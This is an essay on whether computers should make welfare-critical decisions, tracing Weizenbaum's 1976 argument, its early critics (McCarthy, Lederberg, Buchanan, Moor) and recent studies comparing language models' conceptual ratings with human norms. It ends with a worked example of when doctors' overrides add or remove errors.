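# Should computers make ethical and welfare-critical decisions? The debate since Weizenbaum's 1976 book

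## Weizenbaum's argument and the two kinds of limit

In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues that people should keep some tasks away from computers however capable computers become. His main examples are the work of judges and psychotherapists. Several computer scientists attacked the book in the year it came out, and scholars have argued over it since. The dispute is about delegation, which means giving a computer the power to settle a matter rather than asking it for information or advice. It matters most for welfare-critical decisions, which can seriously affect someone's life, health, liberty or livelihood. Examples include sentencing someone to prison and committing a patient to hospital.

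Weizenbaum fled Nazi Germany with his parents at 13 and had spent his career building computer systems. Berry (2023) recounts in *The Limits of Computation* that Weizenbaum worked at General Electric on a system that automated cheque processing for the Bank of America, then moved to MIT in 1963. There he wrote ELIZA, and the public's reaction to it led him towards writing the book.

### ELIZA and its users

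ELIZA, which Weizenbaum described in print in 1966, held conversations in English with a user who typed sentences at a teletype and got printed replies. The program contained no information about the world. It scanned each sentence for keywords from a script and worked on the highest-ranked one. One rule cut the sentence into parts around the keyword, and a second rule put some of those parts into a ready-made frame. If a user typed "You are very helpful", the program swapped the pronoun, isolated "very helpful" and put it into a frame to produce "What makes you think I am very helpful?" If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark like "Please go on" or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

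The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers. Such therapists let the client do most of the talking and largely reflect the client's words back. In one conversation, a woman typed that her boyfriend had made her come there, and the program printed, "Your boyfriend made you come here." When she typed that she was unhappy, it printed a question about whether coming there would help her not to be unhappy. Weizenbaum picked therapy because a psychiatric interview is one of the few conversations in which one party can plausibly know next to nothing about the world, so the program's lack of knowledge would not show.

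Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with DOCTOR. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it alone. He wrote that very short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The ELIZA effect is now the name for the tendency to read far more understanding into a computer's words than the program has.

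These ELIZA stories are anecdotes, and Joshua Lederberg, a geneticist at Stanford, questioned what they show. In his *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, he asked whether the users were confused at all, or whether many of them got something out of the exchange while knowing perfectly well that they were talking to themselves. A machine can move people who know exactly what it is. The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* opens with an example from September 2023, when OpenAI gave ChatGPT a voice and the company's head of safety posted about having had an emotional, personal conversation with it. The ELIZA stories are therefore decent evidence that people get emotionally involved with simple programs, but weaker evidence that people hold false beliefs about them.

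The reaction of professionals alarmed Weizenbaum more. In *A computer method of psychotherapy* (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966), the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two colleagues seriously proposed automated psychotherapy as a medical treatment. Its appeal was that a single computer system could handle several hundred patients an hour at a time when therapists were scarce.

Weizenbaum's objection to computer therapy went beyond whether it would relieve symptoms. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) replied to a harsh review of his book by McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research. He wrote that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, but asked what harm it does to the patient and the surgeon. He feared that patients of a computer therapist would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he could not see how anyone could call that a cure.

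### From "can" to "ought"

Weizenbaum's main objection to computer judges, unlike many people's, did not depend on expecting them to judge badly. He wrote that he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain (page 210). He also thought it wrong to declare things impossible for computers merely because nobody yet knows how to do them (page 198). Weizenbaum quoted both passages in reply to McCarthy, who took him to be saying that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. Lederberg read Weizenbaum similarly, and perhaps also mistakenly, when he attributed to him the prophecy that machines would never match human creative imagination.

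Weizenbaum had conceded so much about what computers can do that he needed a different kind of question. He had already complained in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (Weizenbaum, 1972) that the technological mind asks "will it work?" where a simple man asks "is it good?" His 1976 book developed this complaint into a thesis about limits. In a passage that Angus (1979) quotes in *Wisdom and Machines*, Weizenbaum wrote that questions beginning with "can" do not settle where people may use computers, and that the limits are "ultimately statable only in terms of oughts".

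The book's subtitle, *From Judgment to Calculation*, names the contrast that is supposed to mark those limits. Calculating means following a programmable set of rules that fixes every step, while judging means choosing in the light of values and experience. Weizenbaum also distinguished deciding, which instrumental reason (reasoning about the means to a given end) can do, from choosing, which takes more. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason*, a short summary of the book, adds that judgement can take in things that are not mathematical, such as emotions. Looking up an offence and a criminal record in a sentencing table and reading off the months is calculation, but Weizenbaum would say that a judge who asks whether those months would be right for the person in the dock is exercising judgement.

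Weizenbaum took the contrast between judgement and calculation partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt, who said of American policy-makers in the Vietnam era that they "did not judge; they calculated". Her example shows that leaving a decision to a person does not guarantee judgement. Weizenbaum's case against computers therefore has to be that they can only ever calculate, while people can choose to judge.

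Weizenbaum's most important statement is on page 227. He granted that computers can make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and can flip coins in more sophisticated ways than the most patient human being, but he argued that people ought not to give them such tasks. A computer might sometimes reach the right answer, he wrote, but "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

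The coin comparison helps explain what Weizenbaum meant by "bases". A coin toss could acquit an innocent man, and the verdict would be correct, but it would not be based on anything about him. The comparison seems unfair to computers, since a program that recommends sentences does use facts about the defendant. Weizenbaum therefore also needs to show that the program's use of those facts is closer to the coin than to the judge. He argues that a computer gets its knowledge from a different kind of experience than a human life provides, so its intelligence must always be "alien" to ours over a certain range of human affairs (page 213). That claim is itself disputed, but his conclusion on page 227 depends heavily on it.

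### The projects Weizenbaum would refuse

Weizenbaum also thought scientists should decline to do some research. He considered some projects an attack on life itself, such as a proposal to couple an animal's visual system and brain to computers. He put in the same class any project that substitutes a computer for a human function involving "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love", which includes automated psychotherapy. He said the mere thought of such projects ought to disgust every civilized person. He thought scientists should also decline projects with irreversible side effects that nobody can entirely foresee, such as automatic speech recognition.

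The last example, speech recognition, is a less convincing candidate for refusal today, though Weizenbaum's reasons were not silly. He believed the project's main military sponsor saw it as a long step towards an automated battlefield, and he expected governments to use it to listen in on telephone calls. He also warned, in a passage that Rough Type's *Eliza's world* reproduces, that bringing computers into some complex human activities "may constitute an irreversible commitment". Lederberg shared the worry about wire-tapping, but pointed out that speech recognition might free millions of office workers from transcribing other people's words.

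Bruce Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, raised a more general objection in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976). He noted that almost anything interesting enough to be of use in the next century would have side effects that nobody can foresee, and gave energy, communication and transport as examples. He's right, so the side-effects criterion is close to useless as a rule for choosing research. His objection is much weaker against the ban on substitutes for respect, understanding and love, because you can apply that ban without predicting anything, as long as you know which human function the computer would replace.

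Weizenbaum wrote that his judgements had "no moral force except on myself", a phrase Downes quotes in a short online commentary. He wanted scientists to have the courage to consult their own inner voice. Buchanan objected that knowing someone has consulted his conscience does not necessarily make us feel safer, since we don't know what it tells him.

### Buchanan's reconstruction

Buchanan did the book a service, though, by boiling it down to an argument that people could check. He had some misgivings about collapsing 280 pages into a few lines. His version, lightly reworded, runs:

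- (P1) It is wrong to cause anyone or anything to treat people as less than whole persons.
- (P2) Computers can never fully understand human problems, because they must ignore the parts of human experience that no language can describe.
- (P3) Therefore it is wrong to have computers perform tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

P3 does not follow from P1 and P2, because P1 is about how we treat people, P2 is about what computers understand, and nothing connects the two. The obvious repair is to add a premise that letting something decide a person's case without fully understanding that person amounts to treating them as less than whole. But no human judge or therapist fully understands the person in front of them either, so the repaired argument would rule them out too.

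To get around this, the argument has to rest on a particular kind of understanding that people can have of one another and computers can't. Weizenbaum's remarks about surgeons are the best guide to what he had in mind. He accepted that a surgeon has to keep a psychological distance from the patient while cutting, and asked only that the surgeon, somewhere in his inner being, hold on to his perception of the patient as a whole person. A surgeon can regard a patient this way without knowing everything about them.

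Read this way, the argument is narrower than P3 suggests, because it opposes delegating decisions to computers but not taking advice from them. Nobody objects that a scalpel has no regard for the patient, because the surgeon using it does. The same goes for a program that gives a judge information, as long as the judge still decides the case and sees the defendant as a person.

It is also unclear how much P1 can support. Buchanan observed that we sometimes want to treat people as anonymous entities, as in voting, so either anonymous treatment does not always make someone less than whole or it is not always wrong. Even if delegation does wrong a person, a large enough benefit might justify it. Weizenbaum thought no benefit could, but that is an extra premise, and someone with no prospect of seeing a human therapist has good reason to question it.

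With those pieces in place the argument looks like this:

1. It is wrong to cause anyone or anything to treat people as less than whole persons, and the benefits of delegation never make up for it.
2. Judging and psychotherapy call for a regard for the whole person that people can have and computers never can.
3. To let something without that regard settle a person's case is to cause it to treat that person as less than whole.
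4. So it is wrong to delegate judging and psychotherapy to computers.

This version is valid. It is also more demanding than Buchanan's, because a reasonable person could now deny any of its first three lines.

### Limits of principle and limits of competence

There are two kinds of reason not to let a computer make a decision: limits of principle, which hold however well the computer performs, and limits of competence, which no longer apply once it performs well enough. For example, "It would be wrong for a machine to sentence anyone" states a limit of principle, while "This machine gets too many sentences wrong" states a limit of competence.

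Weizenbaum's sentence about unacceptable bases is of the first sort. He allows that the decision may be correct and objects anyway, "always and necessarily". On the same page (227), he also gives a reason of the second sort, which Angus quotes with approval. Weizenbaum says that "we do not now have any ways of making computers wise", and concludes that we ought not now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. He uses "now" twice, and this reason would no longer hold if someone found a way to make a computer wise.

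In a draft of his review, McCarthy (1976) complained that Weizenbaum was hard to pin down because he made extreme statements and later contradicted them. McCarthy had a point, though the two sentences are compatible. Weizenbaum introduced the one about wisdom as the "most elementary insight" to come out of his discussion, which suggests that he meant it as a minimum that even a reader who rejected the rest should accept. The stronger claim made the book controversial, and it fits better with what he says about alien intelligence and therapy. The distinction still matters because evidence that computers have improved can refute the weaker claim without refuting the stronger one.

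Either kind of limit can be stated with the word "never". Benjamin Kuipers, of MIT's AI laboratory, wrote *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976) after a seminar with Weizenbaum. He argued that there will inevitably be an enormous cultural gulf between humans and an intelligent computer, and that a psychiatrist or a judge needs a lot of common culture with the people they deal with. He concluded that a computer would be inappropriate in these roles "as a technical judgment, rather than as a moral judgment". Even if the gulf never closes, this is a limit of competence, because his objection is that the computer would do the job badly. P2 can also support either kind of limit. If a lack of understanding matters because it leads to bad decisions, the limit is one of competence. For Weizenbaum's argument to work, it must matter even when the decisions are good.

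His objection to machine therapy is harder to classify. McCarthy (1976) thought the lobotomy comparison misdescribed the case, and answered in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* that if lobotomy destroys essential parts of the personality, it doesn't cure people. By that logic, a therapy that taught patients to see themselves as objects would be a bad therapy, and a careful trial could show this. Much of Weizenbaum's objection would then be about a limit of competence. But he also predicted that machine therapy would harm human culture by degrading its image of what it means to be human. A trial that looked only at patients would miss that harm, which could grow as the machines improved and more people used them.

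### The early reviewers

The first reviews of the book, from 1976, were much less friendly to Weizenbaum than later summaries suggest. These summaries often present the reviewers as agreeing with him that computers lack the empathy and moral sense for certain judgements. In November 1976 the *Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory technical reports* published reviews by McCarthy, Lederberg and Buchanan together. McCarthy was the most hostile. He considered work on a computer psychotherapist premature but saw nothing immoral in it, given the usual medical precautions for testing. Lederberg agreed with Weizenbaum that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, but he wanted evidence on whether machine therapy helped people before anyone dismissed it.

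Buchanan thought the book raised questions that every scientist should answer, but he doubted most of Weizenbaum's own conclusions. He preferred to work on programs that could explain their reasoning to a competent person who was able and willing to overrule them. Weizenbaum took Buchanan's review better than McCarthy's. In a message to Buchanan that September, Weizenbaum (1976) called the review "sufficiently deep" that he would want to answer it only after considerable thought, and he did not expect to have the time.

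The warmest of these reviews came three years later, from outside computer science. Ian Angus, writing in a Canadian journal of political and social theory, praised Weizenbaum as a rare example of intellectual responsibility and endorsed his view that the limits on computers are ethical. Even so, Angus finished the book unsure what Weizenbaum meant by judgement. Weizenbaum had described calculation and its defects in detail but had said much less about judgement, which he thought computers lacked.

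## Whether a computer can understand human affairs

Weizenbaum's argument depends on P2, the premise that computers can never fully understand human problems. Buchanan interpreted much of chapters 4 to 9 of the ten-chapter book as support for P2. The book gives two reasons for it. One is the limit of language that Buchanan included in his summary. The other concerns how people and computers acquire knowledge, and Weizenbaum used it to defend himself against McCarthy.

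### The socialisation argument

By a computer's socialisation, Weizenbaum meant the way it acquires knowledge from its experience with the world. A child learns what a promise is by making and breaking promises to people who mind. A computer has no childhood, body or family, so it has to learn about promises in some other way. The argument runs:

1. A being's understanding of human affairs comes from its socialisation.
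2. A computer's socialisation must differ from a human being's.
3. So a computer's intelligence must be alien to ours over some range of human affairs.

The second step is hard to deny, but the third doesn't follow from it, because the same thing can often be learned in different ways. Someone who learned French from a grammar book and someone who grew up in Lyon can both follow a French trial. Weizenbaum needs the extra premise that some understanding depends on how it was acquired.

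He also stated the conclusion much more strongly in some places than in others. In his reply to McCarthy, he cited the mild wording, about "a certain range of human affairs". The philosopher James Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, quotes a much stronger version, which comes just before the remark about flipping coins. In that passage, Weizenbaum says nothing could be more obvious than that a computer's intelligence must be "absolutely alien to any and all authentic human concerns". He calls it a "monstrous obscenity" even to ask what a judge knows that we cannot tell a computer. But the question is fair, and his argument needs an answer to it.

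Weizenbaum also said that no other organism, and certainly no computer, can "confront genuine human problems in human terms", as quoted in Today in Science History's *Joesph Weizenbaum Quotes*. Since he rules out other organisms too, "in human terms" may just mean "as a human being does". If so, only humans can do it by definition, and we learn nothing from the claim about whether a computer could get the problem right.

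*Human-like Computers*, an essay on whether time has proved Weizenbaum wrong, notes that he never distanced himself from his position in the decades that followed. In a 1985 interview excerpted by Today in Science History, he said computers cannot, in principle, ask questions about values, so if people hand social and political problems over to them, "the most important questions will never be asked".

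### The replies of 1976

McCarthy disputed the unstated premise that a large difference in experience is enough to make someone's understanding alien. He pointed to people who are both deaf and blind, who still develop world-views "surprisingly similar" to everyone else's.

McCarthy's example of a deaf-blind child is a good counterexample to the idea that any big gap in experience produces a big gap in understanding, but it is much weaker evidence that a computer could understand human affairs. A deaf-blind child gets hungry, feels pain, has parents who hold her, and learns language from people who spell words into her hand. She lacks two senses but has nearly everything else that Weizenbaum thought mattered. Still, McCarthy did show that Weizenbaum has to say which experiences matter, not just point to a difference.

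Ten years later, in *Reply to Weizenbaum*, McCarthy (1986) went further and imagined a program that learned by scientific experiment how humans operate. It came to know more about us than we do, just as we know more about viruses, bacteria, dogs and apes than they know about themselves. He admitted that this was just an opinion and that he didn't think the problem was ready to be worked on. He compared the dispute to one about whether humanity will ever travel to other galaxies.

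McCarthy's dog comparison only partly supports his argument. A vet knows far more about a dog's kidneys than the dog does, and that is enough to treat it, but the vet has no idea what the world smells like to a dog. Weizenbaum could accept everything McCarthy said about scientific knowledge and still insist that a therapist needs to know what an experience is like for the patient.

Lederberg thought Weizenbaum's arguments for a permanent limit on what machines could imitate were mainly repeated assertions of "his personal faith". As a warning from his own field, he cited some people's belief that chemistry could never explain how a cell reproduces. He blamed that belief for much of the long delay in working out the structure of DNA, which turned out to be remarkably simple. Kuipers similarly called it a matter of personal faith whether some aspects of the world will always escape description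 by scientific methods, though he thought many important ones clearly escaped the methods of his day. Neither remark proves Weizenbaum wrong, but he had offered little evidence that the limit is permanent.

Lederberg did find one "more persuasive kernel" in the book, the need for a human life behind compassion and judgement, which he summed up as "having shared love". This is the best attempt in the early reviews to supply the premise Weizenbaum was missing, because he identifies the experience that matters. In a September 1976 message headed *Weizenbaum book reviews*, Lederberg said he had changed one sentence of his review after Weizenbaum pointed out an unintended reading. He left the remark about love as it was in the draft he had sent McCarthy in March.

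His version is weaker than Weizenbaum's in one respect, because he thought it "unlikely and undesirable", rather than impossible, that anyone would offer machines the experience of shared love. He also applied the test to people, and wanted us to make equally sure that those we trust for ethical leadership have had that experience.

It is unclear how anyone could check this. Lederberg complained that critics who say a program solves problems without "understanding" them do little to help us recognise true understanding by any objective criterion. The same complaint applies to his own kernel. Unless a lack of shared love changes what a judge or a machine does, we have only Lederberg's intuition that it leaves a gap in their understanding. That intuition is not evidence, though I wouldn't dismiss it, since most people share it.

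Kuipers's cultural gulf is easier to test. He believed social scientists could say how much common culture a job requires. If he was right, a researcher could measure whether a given computer has enough of it. The bibliography dblp lists Kuipers's comments with McCarthy's and Weizenbaum's in *SIGART Newsletter, Volume 58*, from June 1976.

The weak word in Weizenbaum's argument is "inevitably". His claim was reasonable when programmers typed in a machine's knowledge rule by rule, but it is much less so now that they can train a machine on a large share of what people have written.

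### Moor's informed outsider

Weizenbaum compared computers, as outsiders to human affairs, to people who are outsiders to another culture. He thought an outsider's bases for a decision "must be inappropriate to the context". Moor replied that this confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. He gave the example of a physician from outside a tribe, who may be better at making medical decisions than anyone in it. He added that a computer may be very competent at making decisions about bacterial infections even though it never has one.

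Moor's physician is an outsider to the tribe's customs, but she is human. She has been ill, knows what pain is, has probably worried about a sick relative, and expects to die one day, so she doesn't need anyone to explain what a patient's wince means. The example therefore shows that someone can decide well without sharing the patient's culture, but leaves open whether a decision-maker that isn't human could do the same.

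Moor's example of the computer addresses that question only for an easy sort of case. Choosing an antibiotic depends on factors such as the type of bacterium, the site of the infection, and the patient's allergies and kidney function, and hardly at all on what a fever feels like. Suppose instead that the patient is dying and someone has to decide whether another month of painful treatment is worth having. The physician can draw on her own experience of pain and of family, while a computer can only draw on what people have said about theirs. Moor would presumably call that more information and say we can test whether it is enough. He might be right, but the infection example doesn't show that he is. He also allowed that there may be good reasons not to give outsiders the power to make some decisions, so he wasn't arguing that competence alone justifies giving it to them.

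Moor's paper also contains an answer to the other ground for P2, that a computer must miss whatever no language can describe. He was discussing the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who argued that all intelligent behaviour involves capacities nobody can program. Moor agreed that people grasp situations as a whole, without noticing any analysis, and made up the example "Christopher Columbus had global recognition which no computer has ever had". A reader gets the pun at once but couldn't say how. Moor replied that a process we are unaware of may still follow rules that a computer could carry out.

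Later developments support him on this point. Computers in 1979 were, as he put it, not good punsters. Current language models can explain a joke like his, and no programmer had to write down the rules for getting it. Our inability to describe a skill is therefore poor evidence that computers can't acquire it.

### Learning from human writing

A language model is a program trained to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text, nearly all of it written by people. *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. That kind of text includes court judgments, advice on divorce and people's accounts of their own breakdowns. A system trained on it has had wide exposure to human culture, so the gulf Kuipers expected has narrowed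 a great deal.

A computer trained on text is still socialised differently from a person. Reading ten thousand accounts of grief is not the same as losing someone, and children learn to talk without the 20,000 years' worth of reading that a model is given. The second step of Weizenbaum's argument therefore still holds. Researchers have started to measure whether this difference affects what the model learns.

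Xu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people blind from birth understand and respond to colour much as sighted people do. These studies are a more precise version of McCarthy's counterexample, and they gave some reason to expect that a lot can be learned from language alone. The researchers then compared people's ratings of 4,442 English words with ratings from two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

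The human ratings came from two existing collections. In the Glasgow norms, people rated words on scales such as how good or bad the thing is, how exciting it is and how easy it is to imagine. In the Lancaster norms, they rated how strongly they experience a concept through each sense and by moving each part of the body. *Words that make SENSE* (2026) reports that the Lancaster norms cover 39,707 words and 3,500 participants. Xu and colleagues gave the models instructions that matched the human raters' instructions, ran each model four times, and measured how closely its ranking of the words followed the human one. A score of 1 means an identical ranking and 0 means no relation.

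| What the ratings were about | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and mental imagery (median) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| How easy a thing is to imagine | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Experience through sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Experience through moving the foot or leg | 0.38 | 0.58 |

These figures are from the 2023 preprint; the journal version came out in 2025. Both models scored above 0.90 on how good or bad a thing is. Xu and colleagues also compared single runs of the models with individual people. On the emotional scales, one run agreed with a person at least as well as two people agreed with each other.

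Copying might explain some of this, since both collections were public before OpenAI trained these models, but it can't easily explain the whole pattern. GPT-3.5 scored above 0.90 on the scale for good and bad but only 0.26 on the scale for ease of imagining, though both scales come from the Glasgow norms.

The results are hard to reconcile with Weizenbaum's view of computer intelligence as alien. Emotion was among the models' strongest areas, where an alien intelligence would be expected to do badly. The models did worse on matters such as how much a concept involves the legs, which is rarely relevant to a court's decision.

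They also show the limits of this kind of test. One of the scales is interoception, meaning sensations from inside the body such as hunger or a racing heart. GPT-4 agreed with individual people on that scale about as closely as they agreed with one another, although it has no body. The test therefore measures knowledge about experience, which someone can have without having had the experience. Lederberg's kernel is about the experience itself, so a high score does not weaken it.

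### What comes to mind unprompted

Another weakness of rating tasks is that they specify what the model should consider. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, avoided this by giving 21 language models a list of abstract nouns and asking for whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind, repeating experiments that psychologists had run on people. They sorted the answers into four kinds: senses and movement, inner states and emotion, social matters, and plain word association. They then checked whether the same nouns drew the same kinds of answer from models and people.

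The models mostly did not match the human pattern. Over 293 nouns, the best model's correlation with it was about 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.26. In a second experiment on 235 abstract words, many of them emotion words, the strongest models scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. The leading models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer feelings. Larger and generally stronger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people.

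When the same team switched to ratings, on 751 nouns, the best model came within about 0.1 of the human level, and larger models did better. The team also examined two of Google's open Gemma models and found internal features that track things like bodily and social content. Strengthening those features made the models produce more answers of the matching kind. So the models contain much of the relevant information but don't produce it on their own the way people do.

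I think this is the best evidence for Weizenbaum on this premise, and it fits his 1985 worry about questions nobody asks. A judge has to notice, without being prompted, when the important thing in a file is how frightened the defendant was. A program that rates fear well when someone mentions it, but rarely mentions it first, could miss what matters in the case.

Listing associations for one word is very different from reading a case file, which at least describes the frightened defendant. The gap may also not be permanent. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that the models' shared pattern may partly reflect similar training data and similar final stages of training, rather than language modelling itself. Rewording the prompts did not close the gap, but different training might. Weizenbaum's argument depends on the gap being impossible to close.

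### Adding images

If language models fall short in understanding because they lack sensory experience, then models that also learn from images should understand more. Xu and colleagues thought they saw this in GPT-4, which had trained on images as well as text. Across 18 scales, its improvement over GPT-3.5 tended to be larger on those more closely related to vision, with a correlation of 0.77. However, OpenAI had published little about how the two models differ, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of the images.

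In *Grounded Concreteness*, Roy, Wang and MacLellan (2026) ran a cleaner comparison. They tested Meta's text-only Llama models against their image-trained counterparts, giving both only text. The image-trained models rated the concreteness of words more as people do, and their advantage was greater on more concrete material.

That's encouraging for words like "table", but judges and therapists deal more often with guilt, consent and trust, which a photograph can't show. Chlapanis and colleagues found that image training did not close the gap on abstract words. Earlier comparisons with human brain activity were mixed, according to *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?* (2026). Image-trained models matched it better in some, and text-only models did in others.

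Part of the trouble may be that models don't use what they have learned. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) reports that image-trained models fail to use their visual representations when they work on text. It also describes an experiment by Lepori and colleagues in which language models read a sequence of steps through a hidden map. The models encoded the map's layout internally but largely failed to use it. This looks a lot like the result with abstract nouns. But the paper also reports that self-distillation, in which a model learns from its own outputs, can help, so the fault is a limit of competence that more training can reduce.

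### The version of P2 that survives

The strongest version of P2 holds that a computer's intelligence is alien to every human concern. Judged by what computers do, this is false, because a program whose ratings of good and bad match ours so closely is not absolutely alien. The version about what no language can describe is also doubtful, because models pick up patterns that nobody has put into words, and some learn from pictures.

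The work on abstract words gives some support to the milder claim about "a certain range of human affairs", but only as a description of present models. To use that claim against a particular computer judge, a critic has to show that the gap in understanding makes the judge's decisions worse.

I think something close to Lederberg's central point survives. No computer in use today has lived a human life, so everything it has learned about fear, guilt or love is second-hand. People rely on second-hand knowledge too. Plenty of judges have never been poor, and few have been to prison. But a judge who has never been in prison has at some point been lonely, or stuck somewhere she badly wanted to leave, and can use that experience to imagine what prison is like. A computer has only other people's accounts to work from. Whether that makes its decisions worse probably depends heavily on the kind of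 decision, and we can only find out by testing.

Even this version doesn't establish the limit in principle that Weizenbaum wanted. It is about what a computer knows, but the repaired argument needs a claim about regard for the whole person. A con man may understand his victim extremely well but have no regard for her. Buchanan saw in 1976 that P2 could not settle the matter alone. He wrote that even if computers can't duplicate all of human intelligence, whether we may sometimes use them in place of people still depends on what P1 means by treating someone as less than a whole person.

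## Competence as the test of what computers may decide

James Moor asked how well a computer decides rather than what it can understand, and he thought only evidence could answer that. In 1979 he held that nobody knew whether computers would ever match people at most kinds of decision, and he faulted enthusiasts and critics alike for pretending to know. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two pioneers of AI research, had predicted in 1958 that machines would handle the whole range of human problems in the "visible future", while Dreyfus thought further significant progress extremely unlikely. AI did make significant further progress, contrary to Dreyfus's prediction, but far more slowly than Simon and Newell had expected.

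### What it takes to decide

Moor distinguished two senses of "decide" in reply to people who deny that computers decide anything. In the narrow sense, deciding is just arriving at a choice, as when someone picks any card for a magic trick. Weizenbaum's coin decides only in this sense. The broad sense also includes the work that leads up to the choice, such as finding and weighing the options.

Moor's example of a computer deciding in the broad sense was Arthur Samuel's checkers program. The program looked a few moves ahead and scored the possible positions with a formula that weighted different features of the board. It adjusted the weights as it played more games, some against itself. It played badly at first but eventually beat a human champion.

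Moor argued that deciding need not be conscious, since people choose their clothes without knowing why and steer through heavy traffic while thinking about something else. These examples show only that a conscious being can make some decisions unconsciously, not that something without consciousness can decide. But this matters little, because a patient whose treatment depends on a program has the same stake in its output whatever we call the process.

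The critic can also object that the people who use the computer make the decisions. Moor answered by distinguishing the ability to decide from the power to decide. Many people may have the ability to make a US president's decisions, but only one person at a time has the power. Voters use the president to make decisions, but the president still makes them. Similarly, a hospital can give a computer the power to choose treatments, and Moor warned that "to delegate decision making power is to delegate control".

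One worry is that people may credit a computer with an ability it lacks. Moor imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff, when it had only identified the 20% of staff with the least seniority. He wanted people to ask exactly what a computer is competent at and how anyone has shown it.

### Records and reasons

How someone shows competence depends on the kind of decision. Under clear standards, every decision is plainly right or wrong. A bet on a horse wins or loses, so a long record of winners proves the bettor's skill even if he can't explain his picks. Under fuzzy standards, at least some decisions are hard to mark as right or wrong. Nobody can count a professor's "correct" grades, but a colleague can judge whether the professor's reasons for particular grades are sound. Most decisions fall between these extremes.

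Moor's main example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s. Buchanan, who reviewed Weizenbaum's book, co-wrote the paper on MYCIN that Moor cites. The program advised doctors on antibiotics for hospital patients with bacterial infections, often before anyone had firmly identified the bacteria. It asked the doctor about laboratory results, allergies, the kidneys and the liver, then applied more than 200 rules, each linking a set of conditions to a conclusion or an action. The doctor could ask why the program needed a piece of information or how it had reached its advice, and it would use the rules to answer.

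In a preliminary evaluation, experts found MYCIN's recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases. Moor noted that experts sometimes disagree about the right therapy, so that figure should be compared with how often they would accept one another's recommendations, which he doesn't report. MYCIN was nearly as good as the experts if they would accept 80%, but much worse if they would accept 98%. The evaluation also measured experts' opinions of the advice, not whether patients got better.

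Moor took the same approach to Weizenbaum's complaint that computers decide on "bases" nobody should accept. He found "bases" ambiguous. It could mean the computer's internal workings, but we normally judge human experts without inspecting theirs, and a computer that outperformed us would very likely work differently from us. It could also mean the justifications a computer can give, but a computer might conceivably offer superb ones, from detailed precedents to a new theory of justice. This is a good reply, but Weizenbaum could still object that nobody behind the reasons regards the defendant as a person, and a test of competence would not address that objection.

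Relying on reasons also has a weakness, because people can give excellent reasons that had nothing to do with why they decided as they did. MYCIN was unusual because its explanations came from the rules it had actually used. An explanation from a human judge or a language model may not reflect how the decision was made.

### Three dubious maxims

Competence alone doesn't settle whether to delegate a decision to a computer. Moor next considered three rules that might limit delegation, which he called "dubious maxims", and gave a counterexample to each.

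The first maxim forbids computers to make any decision that humans want to make. It has some appeal, since a computer that told you which shoe to put on first would make your life worse for no benefit. But Moor thought there would be a powerful moral case for letting a computer diagnose and treat disease, whatever people preferred, if it was so much better at this than doctors that it saved many lives.

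His answer is more convincing against some people's wishes than others'. A doctor who wants to keep diagnosing has a weak claim if patients die as a result. A patient who wants a human to decide about her own body has a much stronger claim, because she may normally refuse even life-saving treatment.

The second maxim forbids computers from making decisions that humans can make more competently. Moor's counterexamples were dull factory work and long space voyages, where it might be better to accept somewhat worse decisions to spare people the boredom or danger.

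The third maxim forbids computers to make any decision that humans cannot override. It is one form of human sign-off, the rule that a person must approve, or be able to reverse, what a computer decides. This maxim seemed to Moor the most reasonable of the three. But he asked readers to suppose that computers drove cars with far fewer deaths than people did, and that accidents rose sharply whenever people took over. In that case, he saw a persuasive argument for not letting people take over.

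These counterexamples refute the maxims as absolute prohibitions, but each maxim may still be a sound default. A sensible hospital might well start from all three and require strong evidence before departing from any of them.

### When overriding adds errors

Suppose a hospital tests whether doctors should be able to override a computer by comparing three arrangements on the same 1,000 cases. Doctors alone make 100 errors, and the computer alone makes 40. When doctors can override the computer, they correct 20 of its errors but also overrule it in 60 cases that it had got right. That leaves 40 − 20 + 60 = 80 errors.

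So a human check can make a good system worse, even though the doctors catch half of the computer's mistakes. If the hospital only compares the 80 errors with the 100 that doctors used to make, it will see an improvement and could easily miss that the computer alone would have made half as many.

Before the hospital bans overrides, though, it should look at how serious the errors are. If each of the 20 corrected errors would have killed someone, and each of the 60 new ones means an extra night in hospital, the overrides are well worth having. In general, overrides do more good than harm if the corrected errors are on average more than three times as bad as the new ones.

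The hospital could also let doctors override the computer only when they suspect a mislabelled blood sample. Suppose 15 of the 20 good overrides, but only 5 of the 60 bad ones, involved such a sample. The total would then fall to 40 − 15 + 5 = 30 errors, fewer than under any other arrangement so far.

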